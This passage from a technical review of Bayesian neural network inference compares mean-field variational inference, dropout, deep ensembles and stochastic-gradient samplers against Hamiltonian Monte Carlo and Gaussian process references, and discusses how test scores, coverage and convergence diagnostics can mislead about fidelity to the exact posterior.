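Practitioners often multiply the KL term by a factor below one, which gives the data more influence. In *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network*, Descours, Huix and colleagues (2023) analysed networks in which this factor is inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. They proved that training then has a well-defined limit, though that limit need not be the exact posterior.

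Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out the answer in October 2026 for a case simple enough to solve, a network with one hidden layer and linear units. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to unit size. The best mean-field approximation then leaves all the hidden units but one with zero mean weights. Above a certain width it gives up on the last one too, and the predictive mean is exactly zero. With $n$ observations, $d$ inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and least-squares coefficients $R$, this happens whenever

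$$M>\frac{(n/\sigma^2)^2\,\|R\|^2}{d}.$$

For 100 observations, ten inputs, a noise variance of 1 and coefficients with $\|R\|=1$ (so that signal and noise are equally strong), the threshold is 1,000 units, an ordinary width. The exact infinite-width posterior would predict 91% of the least-squares value. As the network widens further, the mean-field variance approaches the prior's, which is 11 times the exact posterior's. Mean-field inference therefore greatly overestimates uncertainty here, although it underestimates it in a gap between clusters.

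They then let the factor on the KL term shrink as a power of the width. The table gives the limits at one test input in their simulation, which used 40 observations and two inputs.

| Inference | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinite width | 1.026 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, KL term at full weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean-field, factor shrinking as $M^{-1/2}$, tuned to match the mean | 1.026 | 0.5 |
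| Mean-field, factor shrinking as $M^{-3/4}$ | 2.051 | 0.5 |
| Mean-field, factor shrinking as $M^{-1}$, tuned to match the variance | 2.051 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, factor shrinking as $M^{-5/4}$ | 2.051 | 0 |

By the time reweighting starts to reduce the variance, the mean has overshot its exact value and reached the least-squares prediction, which is twice the exact value here. Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved that no schedule of this form recovers both the exact mean and the exact variance. A practitioner who tunes the factor until the predictions look sensible can therefore get one of them right and still have an approximate predictive distribution that doesn't match the exact one. The proof covers linear units and the best possible mean-field solution. It remains open whether non-linear networks behave the same way, or whether gradient-based training reaches that solution at large widths.

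## Small regression experiments compared with a near-exact posterior

The theorems limit what an approximation can represent, but they don't establish what the exact predictive distribution looks like or which distribution training will find. Small regression experiments can address both questions. The experimenter fixes the network, prior and likelihood, changes only the inference method, and compares each approximate predictive with a reference for the same model, so any large difference must come from the inference. Long HMC runs are feasible at this scale, and the infinite-width Gaussian process provides a second reference.

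### The two-cluster test

Foong and colleagues used a dataset whose two-dimensional inputs cluster around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Their ReLU networks had 50 units in each hidden layer. They fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.1 and chose a prior that gives the network's output a standard deviation between 10 and 15 at the cluster centres. For the network with one hidden layer, they drew 250,000 HMC samples after 10,000 warm-up steps. They trained MFVI and dropout (at a 5% rate) for 100,000 steps each on the full dataset.

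The HMC and Gaussian process predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain near the origin than at the clusters. The exact posterior therefore appears to have in-between uncertainty. MFVI and dropout were as confident in the middle of the gap as at the data.

To measure the error, Foong and colleagues defined an overconfidence ratio at each input,

$$\gamma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{GP}}(f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}_{q}(f(x))}},$$

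which is the reference standard deviation divided by the approximate one. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and a ratio of 10 means that the approximation reports a tenth of the standard deviation it should. They computed it at 300 evenly spaced points along the line from (−1.2, −1.2) to (1.2, 1.2), which passes through both clusters. HMC's ratios stayed close to 1. For MFVI and dropout, the ratio was often around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, so no single rescaling could correct both errors.

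The ratio leaves out the observation noise, which would hide part of the error. Suppose the reference standard deviation at a cluster is 0.03 and an approximation gives 0.05. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 brings the total standard deviations to 0.104 and 0.112, a difference that hardly affects a forecast of the next observation. The difference between 0.03 and 0.05 could still affect a method that ranks inputs by their epistemic uncertainty.

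### Deeper networks, other priors and more inputs

Foong and colleagues repeated the test with up to ten hidden layers, adjusting the prior so that its spread over functions stayed roughly constant. MFVI and dropout made the same errors at every depth.

They ran HMC only on networks with one or two hidden layers because they had difficulty ensuring convergence in larger models. They drew a million samples for the network with two hidden layers, which has 2,751 weights and biases. For networks with three to ten layers, the only reference is the Gaussian process, although these networks have just 50 units per layer. Their finite width probably doesn't explain the main result. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed closely at one and two layers, and finite width would have to reduce the standard deviation in the gap about tenfold for the approximations to be right in the deeper networks. But an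 error in the reference could account for some of the milder underconfidence at the clusters in deep networks.

The size of the error also depends on the prior. With a much narrower prior, both methods tended to be less overconfident in the gap and more underconfident at the data, especially in deep networks. The factor of ten is therefore specific to one model and dataset, but the pattern of errors appeared with both priors. Foong and colleagues used a 5% dropout rate throughout, so the experiment doesn't rule out a better match at another rate for deep networks. For networks with one hidden layer, the theorem applies at every rate.

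In a version with five inputs, they placed two clusters at random positions on a sphere and drew the outputs from the infinite-width Gaussian process. The line between two random clusters generally doesn't meet the conditions of the mean-field theorem, but the problem still appeared. With one hidden layer, both methods were often *more* confident between the clusters than at them. With three, they either understated the uncertainty between the clusters or were about as uncertain at the clusters as between them.

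Five input dimensions is still a small number. Foong and colleagues consider in-between uncertainty most relevant to low-dimensional regression, such as modelling measurements over space and time, where new inputs often fall between those already observed.

*Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) used a more realistic engineering problem, predicting stresses inside fibre-reinforced composites, and compared the variance from each faster method with HMC's. No dropout configuration was accurate on every measure of error. Bayes by Backprop, a standard form of MFVI, outperformed almost all of them, and the paper describes its uncertainty estimates as reasonably accurate. HMC took about 66.5 hours to train.

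This result is more favourable to MFVI than the two-cluster test, but the study averaged errors over a test dataset instead of examining a gap. An average can hide a large error in a region with few test points. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) reuses the two-cluster idea to test a different variational method and avoids this problem by evaluating predictions inside and between the clusters separately.

### Starting from a good solution

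In deeper networks, the failure could arise because the optimiser never reaches a good approximation or because a bad one scores higher on the ELBO. Foong and colleagues first confirmed that good approximations exist for networks of ordinary size. They trained networks with two hidden layers to match a target mean and variance directly, and both MFVI's family of distributions and dropout's could fit a peak in variance in the gap.

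They then used such a fit as the starting point for ordinary training:

1. They drew a dataset from the infinite-width Gaussian process and gave the network the true noise level, so that the model suited the data.
2. For 50,000 steps, they trained the approximation to match the mean and variance of the exact Gaussian process posterior, including its in-between uncertainty.
3. They shifted the objective gradually from this matching loss to the usual training objective, in stages of 10,000 steps.
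4. They trained on the usual objective alone for another 100,000 steps.

The in-between uncertainty disappeared under both methods. A poor starting point can't be the explanation, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

For MFVI, raising the ELBO brought the approximation closer to the exact posterior in weight space, as measured by KL divergence, but moved its predictions further from the reference.

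The experiment leaves open whether the best possible ELBO solution has in-between uncertainty. Many weight distributions give the same predictive mean and variance, so a different one might have higher variance in the gap and also a much higher ELBO. But training moved away from its starting solution and didn't find such an alternative, which is enough to show a practical problem.

Foong and colleagues set two criteria for an approximate method: its family of distributions must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must select one. In these results, MFVI and dropout fail the first criterion with one hidden layer. With two or more, their families contain distributions with the right mean and variance at each input, but the methods don't select them. A more flexible family would therefore not necessarily help a deep network unless the objective also favoured the better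 distributions in it.

### Why test scores can rank methods differently

Most papers on BNN inference report scores on held-out data instead of comparing their predictions with a reference posterior. The score is often the test log-likelihood, which is the average log density that the predictive distribution gives to the held-out outputs. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, tested whether such scores indicate how closely a method's predictions match the exact posterior's. They compared ten methods with HMC, using a standard Gaussian prior on every weight and, for regression, one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units.

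The first regression task was a cubic curve, $0.1x^3$, with training data on both sides of a gap from −1 to 1. The second was a wavy curve with only two training points in its middle region. The table gives results for HMC and five of the methods. Probabilistic backpropagation fits independent Gaussians to the weights, as MFVI does, but by a different rule. Stochastic-gradient HMC is a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC. The table's widths are for 95% predictive intervals, averaged over the test inputs.

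| Method | Cubic: test log-likelihood | Cubic: interval width | Wavy: test log-likelihood | Wavy: interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 1.79 |
| MFVI | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.81 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 1.50 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 2.62 |

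Probabilistic backpropagation had the best log-likelihood of all the methods on the cubic task and the worst on the wavy one. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the cubic task and 0.2 in the wavy one, which on its own gives intervals of width 1.96 and 0.78. The method's intervals were 2.01 and 0.81 wide, so they included almost no uncertainty about the function in either task. This didn't hurt its score on the cubic curve, where its predictions were accurate. On the wavy curve, its log-likelihood was very low because its typical error was 2.92, far more than such narrow intervals allow for.

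HMC scored worse on the cubic task because the model was poorly suited to the data. Under the prior, the network's output at $x=0$ has a standard deviation of about 5, but the true curve stays within 0.1 of zero throughout the gap. An exact posterior for this model should be uncertain there, which lowers its log-likelihood. The other usual scores were no better as measures of fidelity to the posterior, since every method's 95% intervals contained all the test points and several methods had smaller errors than HMC.

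MFVI's average interval on the cubic task was slightly wider than HMC's, although Yao and colleagues say its predictions have too little variance. Both can be true if the intervals are too narrow in the gap and too wide near the data, as they were in the two-cluster test.

Yao and colleagues recommend synthetic data on which HMC is well calibrated, because a good score is then better evidence of fidelity to the posterior. They designed the wavy task for this purpose, and HMC scored well on it, although its 95% intervals covered only 86% of the test points. The scores were still imperfect evidence, since a variational method based on a different divergence had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble (−5.41 against −6.65) despite having about twice the error and intervals more than four times as wide.

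They judged stochastic-gradient HMC the most similar to HMC, though it tended to overstate uncertainty, yet it had the lowest log-likelihood in the cubic task. They based this comparison with HMC on plots of the predictions and didn't calculate a distance from the HMC predictive distribution, so the study is stronger evidence against using the scores to measure fidelity than for any particular ranking of the methods by fidelity.

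Yao and colleagues ran two more checks that bear on why the approximations failed. In one, they started three of the variational methods from the average of the HMC weight samples, which made little difference to the predictions. This is a weaker test than the good starting point in Foong and colleagues' experiment, because the sampled networks can number their hidden units differently, so their average may not be a good network. In the other, they fitted a single Gaussian with full correlations to the HMC samples from the cubic task. The individual weights looked close to normally distributed, but the fitted Gaussian's predictions differed greatly from HMC's in both mean and variance. Allowing correlations between weights was therefore not enough to reproduce the exact predictive distribution, even when the Gaussian was fitted to HMC's own samples.

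An approximation can also score a higher test log-likelihood by overstating uncertainty. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, showed this in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior can be calculated from a formula instead of estimated by sampling. They generated 100 observations whose noise varied with the input and fitted a model that assumed constant noise. A mean-field approximation was almost exact. When they widened it, the test log-likelihood rose, because the wider predictions made up for noise the model had left out. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. The best-scoring approximation gave −0.29 to 1.99, so an analyst who chose it would no longer conclude that the slope was positive.

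With enough test data, the log-likelihood measures how close a predictive distribution is to the process that generated the data. The exact predictive is close to that process only if the model is good and there is enough data. Deshpande and colleagues found that ranking approximations by test log-likelihood can disagree with ranking them by closeness to the exact posterior. This can happen even when the model is correct, because a posterior based on limited data can still be some distance from the true process.

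### When HMC has the worse coverage

Sheinkman and Wade, in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the two-cluster test. They found that MFVI generally gave better uncertainty estimates than HMC. They trained networks on 500 noisy observations of the curve $x^2\sin(10x)$, varying three things:

- the width of a single hidden layer, from 20 to 2,000 units;
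- the depth, from one to six layers of 20 units;
- the activation function, either ReLU or sigmoid.

The best inference method depended on the architecture. With one hidden layer, HMC made more accurate predictions than MFVI for every combination of width and activation function. With sigmoid units, MFVI failed to fit the data at widths of 1,000 and 2,000 and returned to the prior, as the theorem on wide networks predicts. With ReLU units, MFVI still fit the data, and its accuracy and coverage generally improved with depth, while HMC's performance got worse. HMC was also much slower. One run on the 20-unit ReLU network took as long as 35 MFVI runs, and going from one layer to six multiplied HMC's running time by more than 15 for ReLU and 30 for sigmoid.

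HMC did worst on coverage, the share of test points for which a 95% interval contains the true value. Its intervals for the underlying function were too narrow, and usually more so than MFVI's. When Sheinkman and Wade tested the networks on inputs outside the range of the training data, HMC's coverage fell almost to zero.

Coverage measures whether intervals contain the truth, so it has the same weakness as the log-likelihood. The result could mean that HMC had not converged, or that the exact posterior for this model is itself overconfident and MFVI's errors happened to help. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC explored a posterior with many peaks poorly, and their runs were short. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier version with slightly different priors, they report 1,000 warm-up steps followed by 1,000 to 4,000 samples. Foong and colleagues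 used 250,000 samples for a network with 50 hidden units. Haußmann and colleagues describe HMC as a principled reference only when it has enough samples and a well-tuned integrator, and Sheinkman and Wade's runs may not meet that standard.

However, one of Sheinkman and Wade's checks counts against this explanation. In the earlier version, they combined HMC runs from ten random starting points, which barely changed the coverage. If each run had been stuck near a different peak, with different predictions, the combined intervals should have been wider.

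The model may be part of the problem because its prior for the noise level is concentrated near zero, well below the noise in the data. A model with too low a noise level fits some of the noise as signal, so its exact posterior over functions can be too narrow. In that case, longer HMC runs wouldn't improve the coverage. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no second reference, such as the infinite-width Gaussian process, to check HMC against.

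Other comparisons favour sampling. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than approximate methods, including MFVI, in tests that included regression with three hidden layers. It combined 1,000 samples from each of several chains. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also found sampling the most reliable, and reported that MFVI was more sensitive to the architecture and activation function. These comparisons, too, measure usefulness, so they can't establish which method was closer to the exact predictive distribution in Sheinkman and Wade's networks.

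## Large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs used as a reference

Most of the regression experiments used networks with a few thousand weights or fewer. The image classifiers that practitioners use are far larger, and the infinite-width Gaussian process can't be used to check them because its exact formulas apply only to regression. Long HMC runs are therefore the main reference for these classifiers, and the accuracy of any fidelity measurement depends on how well the run samples the exact posterior.

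In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues produced the best-known HMC reference by sampling the posterior of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 512 TPU devices (Google's machine-learning chips) and kept 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each device held exactly 80. They also replaced ReLU units with a smoother function, because HMC accepts more proposals when the posterior surface has no kinks.

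The main setting in HMC is how long to simulate the particle's motion before taking a sample. They chose

$$\tau=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with that standard deviation, the particle would swing back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on the random push and not on where it started, so each sample would be independent of the one before. The real posterior isn't a round Gaussian, but they argue that in large networks the prior mostly sets its scale.

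With a prior variance of 1/5, the trajectory length $\tau$ is about 0.70. At a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed the gradient over all the training images. Longer steps would have needed fewer gradients per sample, but HMC would have rejected more proposals. In short trials, the average acceptance probability was 72% at this step size and 12.5% at a step size 50 times larger.

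The run consisted of three chains with separate starting points. Each chain contributed 240 samples after its first 50 were discarded, for a total of 720. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, which is far too much for training a classifier in practice. The run was proposed only as a tool for studying the posterior.

### How close the cheaper methods come

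Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's on the CIFAR-10 test images, using two measures. Agreement is the share of images for which both give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation measures the distance between the class probabilities themselves:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_j\big|\hat p(y=j\mid x_i)-q(y=j\mid x_i)\big|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the HMC predictive and $q$ is the approximate one. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If HMC gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, and another method gives them 60% and 40%, the two agree on the class and the total variation is 0.1. If the probabilities are 51% and 49% under HMC and the reverse under the other method, they disagree on the class although the total variation is only 0.02.

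The table lists the methods in order of total variation. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
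| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinarily trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Langevin dynamics is the simplest of the stochastic-gradient samplers, and stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum to it. A cyclical schedule repeatedly raises and lowers the step size so that the sampler can move to new regions and then explore them. Preconditioning gives each weight a step size suited to it.

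The best of these samplers is about a third further from HMC than the HMC chains are from one another. Deep ensembles are 55% further and MFVI is 84% further. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles had a lower total variation on CIFAR-10 than Langevin dynamics and plain stochastic-gradient HMC, but their table shows the opposite, with 0.115 for deep ensembles, 0.110 for Langevin dynamics and 0.109 for stochastic-gradient HMC. The difference is small, and the table supports their broader conclusion that deep ensembles are about as close to HMC as Langevin dynamics and clearly closer than MFVI.

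The ranking by fidelity is almost the same as the ranking by accuracy. When fidelity is measured by total variation, the only difference is that the preconditioned sampler ranks above the deep ensemble, even though the ensemble is a percentage point more accurate. Part of this similarity arises because two classifiers that are both right about an image must agree on it, so accurate methods tend to agree with an accurate reference however they do inference. The similarity alone therefore doesn't show that faithful inference makes a network accurate. The two rankings differ more on corrupted versions of the photographs.

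Ranking the methods by calibration gives a quite different order. HMC was underconfident on the ordinary test images, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Deep ensembles and MFVI were more confident than HMC and were the best calibrated of the methods compared. Langevin dynamics and the preconditioned sampler were closer to HMC in confidence and were also underconfident. A practitioner choosing by calibration could pick MFVI, even though its predictions matched HMC's less closely than those of any other method in the table except the single network.

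Agreement and total variation compare only the averaged class probabilities, one image at a time, so a method could score well in the table while getting the epistemic uncertainty wrong.

### A competition scored on closeness to HMC

In a NeurIPS 2021 competition, entrants tried to match HMC's predictions instead of the true labels. The light track used CIFAR-10, and an extended track added regression and medical images. Each task had a prescribed network, so all entries for that task were compared on the same model. Teams made hundreds of submissions, according to the organisers' account, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022).

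An early version of IVON, a method described in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), won both tracks. Like MFVI, IVON gives each weight an independent Gaussian, but it learns the variances inside an optimiser similar to those used in ordinary training. The winning entry, Multi-IVON, combined several separately trained IVON solutions. On CIFAR-10 it had an agreement of 78.7% with HMC and a total variation of 0.198. Multi-SWAG, which combines several SWAG approximations, had 77.8% and 0.219, and a method called SAE had 77.3% and 0.210.

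These figures are worse than the 92.7% in the earlier table, but they mostly measure agreement on corrupted images, and they come from a smaller network with five layers. *SAE* (Delaunoy and Louppe, 2022) describes the test set as 20% clean CIFAR-10 images and 80% images at the fourth of five levels of corruption. With a training budget of 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), SAE had an agreement of 77.2% and a total variation of 0.212 on this mixture, which almost exactly matches its competition score. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-20, the same budget gave 85.6% and 0.176.

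The differences between the leading entries were also small compared with the effect of more training. When Delaunoy and Louppe trained SAE for 10,000 epochs, it reached 78.7% and 0.200 on the mixed test set, level with the winner. Fidelity varied more between tasks than between these methods. With 10,000 epochs, SAE agreed with HMC on 92% of film reviews and 89% of medical images.

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* notes that all the winning entries represented several peaks of the posterior, and concludes that covering multiple peaks is relatively important. This is reasonable, although the entries differed in other ways too. It also fits a plot by Izmailov and colleagues of the posterior density on a flat slice through three samples from one HMC chain. The samples appeared to lie in three separate peaks. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated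 peaks, so they inferred that the peaks connect through other dimensions, forming a large region of irregular shape. One Gaussian can't cover such a region well, even if it allows correlations, but several Gaussians in different places can cover more of it. That may be why a mixture of Gaussians could win even though each one treated the weights as independent.

### Whether the HMC chains converged

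All these measurements treat the HMC samples as samples from the exact posterior. Nobody can prove that they are, so Izmailov and colleagues checked for signs that they are not, mainly with a diagnostic called R-hat. It compares the variance of a quantity across all the chains pooled together with its average variance within a single chain. R-hat is close to 1 if every chain explores the same distribution, and rises above 1 if the chains are stuck in different places, because the pooled variance is then larger.

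About 91% of the R-hat values for the class probabilities on the test images were below 1.1, as were 98% of those for a text classifier trained on film reviews. The results for individual weights were worse. Most had low R-hat values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, which are what matter for fidelity.

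However, an R-hat threshold of 1.1 is fairly loose for this purpose. Izmailov and colleagues report that for some images, successive samples in a chain alternated between giving the true class probabilities near 1 and near 0. Suppose such a probability has a standard deviation of 0.4 within each chain. R-hat stays below 1.1 as long as the variance of the chain averages is less than a tenth of the variance within a chain, so the averages can have a standard deviation of almost 0.13. If a chain's 240 samples were independent, that standard deviation would be about 0.026. The chains could thus pass the test even if their averages, which make up the predictive distribution, differed several times more than they would if the samples were independent.

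*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the published samples. It counted the chains as agreeing on an image only if all three predicted the same class, a stricter test than comparing one chain with the other two combined. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% of the images with certain kinds of corruption. The chains' accuracy differed by up to 8 percentage points on some corruptions, and the second chain was the least accurate on all of them.

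Chains with a finite number of samples will always disagree somewhat. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by drawing samples at random, with replacement, from the first chain. These agreed on more than 94% of the images in every test set, including the test sets where the real chains agreed on fewer than 60%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that each chain explored only part of the range of predictions under the posterior, and that more chains would probably have found regions the first three missed.

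Their resampling probably understates the noise, because it treats successive samples from a chain as independent when they may be correlated. But strong correlation would mean the chains were too short, which also counts against using them as an exact reference. There was a milder sign of the same problem in the original study, where agreement between one chain and the other two fell from 94% on ordinary images to 86% on average across corruptions.

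A possible reason is that the training data constrain predictions on ordinary photographs much more than on corrupted ones. Two chains can settle in different regions of weight space that both fit the training images, and their predictions then differ noticeably only on inputs unlike those images. This would explain why the chains could pass a convergence test on ordinary images and fail one on corrupted images. Researchers therefore need to check convergence on the inputs for which they will use the reference.

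Errors in the reference seem to have a limited effect on the fidelity table, which uses ordinary images. If the three chains' errors were independent and averaged to zero, a distance of 0.074 between one chain and the other two would put the combined reference about 0.035 from the exact predictive. Such errors would add roughly equally to every method's distance and preserve the large differences, so MFVI would probably still rank below the deep ensemble. The order of the four methods with distances between 0.109 and 0.115 is much less certain. The calculation also can't account for a region that all three chains missed. If the stochastic-gradient samplers tend to miss the same regions as HMC, the table would overstate their fidelity.

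The competition's results are harder to interpret because four-fifths of its CIFAR images were corrupted. Sharma and colleagues' figures don't transfer directly, since the reference came from a different network, but they are good reason to doubt that small differences in score reflect differences in fidelity.

### Newer samplers

Few groups could repeat a run on 512 devices. Sommer and Rügamer review more recent samplers that need far less computation and can handle networks with tens of millions of weights. With many of these, the user first trains several networks in the ordinary way, then runs a chain from each in parallel. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling then takes about as long as the training did, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long.

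Many of the samplers also omit HMC's accept-or-reject test. Sommer and Rügamer defend this by arguing that in very high dimensions the test rejects most proposals unless the steps are tiny, so a sampler with a realistic compute budget produces too few distinct samples. The 2021 study had the same difficulty, with frequent rejections even at a modest step size.

The predictive results are strong:

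- On a small regression problem about aerofoil noise, a deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match the test log-likelihood of a single chain with 1,000 samples.
- For an image model with 22 million weights, sampling had an average log predictive density of −0.77 and a deep ensemble had −0.99, with equal accuracy.
- For a convolutional network with 73 million weights, sampling lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.56 to 0.31 and the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. The comparison was with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from late in training.

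The advantage did not hold in an experiment on fine-tuning the language model Llama 3, where the sampled version had a slightly higher loss on English text than the ordinarily trained one (4.40 against 4.20).

These scores measure usefulness rather than distance from a reference posterior, and the regression experiments showed that a method can score better without matching that posterior more closely.

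Starting chains from trained networks can also distort the predictive distribution by giving regions of the posterior the wrong weight. Suppose ten chains start from ten networks and each stays near its starting point. If the region around one of them holds 90% of the posterior probability, it should get 90% of the weight in the prediction, but averaging the chains equally gives it 10%. The mixture is then wrong even if each chain describes its own region well. Given enough time, a correct sampler would move between the regions and fix the proportions. But Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that in high dimensions a sampling path stays in a limited area, and they favour many parallel chains to improve exploration.

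Sommer and Rügamer also criticise the tools for detecting such failures. Diagnostics on individual weights give little information about the predictions, while those on predictions can rate chains highly for resembling one another even when the chains have missed much of the posterior. They consider better ways of judging convergence an open problem, and claim only that sampling is a substantially better approximation than the alternatives.

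That claim is plausible and could be tested directly on CIFAR-10. The samples from the 2021 run are public, so one could run a newer sampler on the same ResNet-20, with the same prior and training images, and calculate its total variation distance from HMC. In the 2021 table, several stochastic-gradient samplers without the correction step came closer to HMC than deep ensembles did, which supports the case for sampling. But the recent results that Sommer and Rügamer tabulate are for other networks and include only predictive scores.

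### Whether a deep ensemble approximates the posterior

Deep ensembles came closer to HMC than MFVI did, even though deep ensembles, unlike MFVI, are not derived from Bayes' rule. Researchers disagree about whether this makes an ensemble a posterior approximation. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* argues against treating ensembles as a "non-Bayesian" alternative to the usual single-peak methods, whereas Sommer and Rügamer say ensembles are valid approximations only in special cases.

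*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles of separately trained networks can be read as approximate Bayesian inference. The aim is to estimate the predictive integral, and a limited number of network evaluations will estimate it better if they cover different functions. Networks trained from separate starting points usually reach different solutions that all fit the data, whereas many samples from around one peak of the posterior may give nearly the same predictions and so add little to the average.

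That paper also compared a deep ensemble of 50 networks and a variational method with HMC on a small regression problem. The HMC reference used 200 chains, each started from a network already trained for 3,000 steps. If the chains didn't move far from their starting points, the reference would resemble a large ensemble, which would favour the deep ensemble. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence because that run used far longer trajectories.

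An ensemble with an unlimited number of members can reproduce the exact posterior in some linear models. Suppose a model has two weights with independent standard Gaussian priors, and one noise-free observation shows that their sum is 2. Each ensemble member starts at a random draw from the prior and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. Training always changes both weights by the same amount, so it brings their sum to 2 and leaves their difference unchanged. Across the ensemble, the difference therefore keeps its prior distribution. It does so in the exact posterior too, because the observation contains no information about the difference.

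The match depends on every detail of that recipe. Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior when the goal is to find the posterior's peak. In the example, weight decay pulls every member to the same point, with both weights close to 1, so the ensemble has no spread. An ensemble of non-linear networks still has spread under weight decay because there are many solutions, but the optimiser determines how often training reaches each one, and those frequencies need not match the posterior probabilities.

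Anchored ensembles are meant to repair this. A penalty pulls each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. According to Delaunoy and Louppe, the resulting solutions approximately follow the posterior when the prior and likelihood are Gaussian. The approximation can be rough even in a simple case. For one weight with a prior variance of 1 and one observation with a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.5, but the anchored ensemble's is 0.25. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each member's copy of the observation would raise it to 0.5.

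SAE applies the same idea with less compute. It moves the anchor in small steps and retrains briefly after each one, which can produce hundreds of members from a single run. In Delaunoy and Louppe's measurements on the ResNet-20, increasing an ordinary anchored ensemble from 10 members to 100 reduced its total variation from HMC only from 0.201 to 0.199, so a shortage of members was not the main source of error. SAE reached 0.133 with the same 10,000 epochs. In the 2021 study, a plain deep ensemble of 50 networks had 0.115. The training schedules differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that the more Bayesian derivation improved fidelity.

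Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation of why ensembles work that doesn't treat the members as posterior samples. They start from the bootstrap, which refits a model to many randomly reweighted copies of the data and measures uncertainty by the variation between the fits. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, the mutual information calculated from these fits approaches the Bayesian mutual information between the label and the weights.

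A neural network fitted to reweighted data varies with the data weights and the random seed, which controls the starting point and the order of training. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a part for each. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it should capture the seed part and miss the data part. They tested this on four classification tasks. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across test points, with the seed part of the bootstrap estimate as the unit.

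| Task | Part due to reweighting the data | Deep ensemble's estimate | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger in every task, and the ensemble tracked it well. By these slopes, the ensemble captured very roughly 80% of the total bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and a little over half on the skin lesions. The high rank correlations suggest that the ensemble would order the test points much as the seed part does.

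Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of Bayesian uncertainty. Their argument is weakest in the step from the theorem to the experiments. The theorem assumes a correct model with identifiable weights and a well-behaved maximum-likelihood estimate. Under those conditions, training that reached the best fit would give the same answer from every seed, so differences between seeds would add nothing to the uncertainty estimate. The proof therefore supports the part of the estimate that comes from reweighting the data, while deep ensembles capture the part that comes from changing the seed. They acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks.

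They also suggest that a practitioner who wants to reduce uncertainty may gain more from training a larger ensemble than from collecting data. This makes sense for variation between training runs, which averaging can remove, but not for epistemic uncertainty under the exact posterior, which depends on the model and the data rather than the amount of computation. The two quantities are therefore different, even if they often rank inputs similarly.

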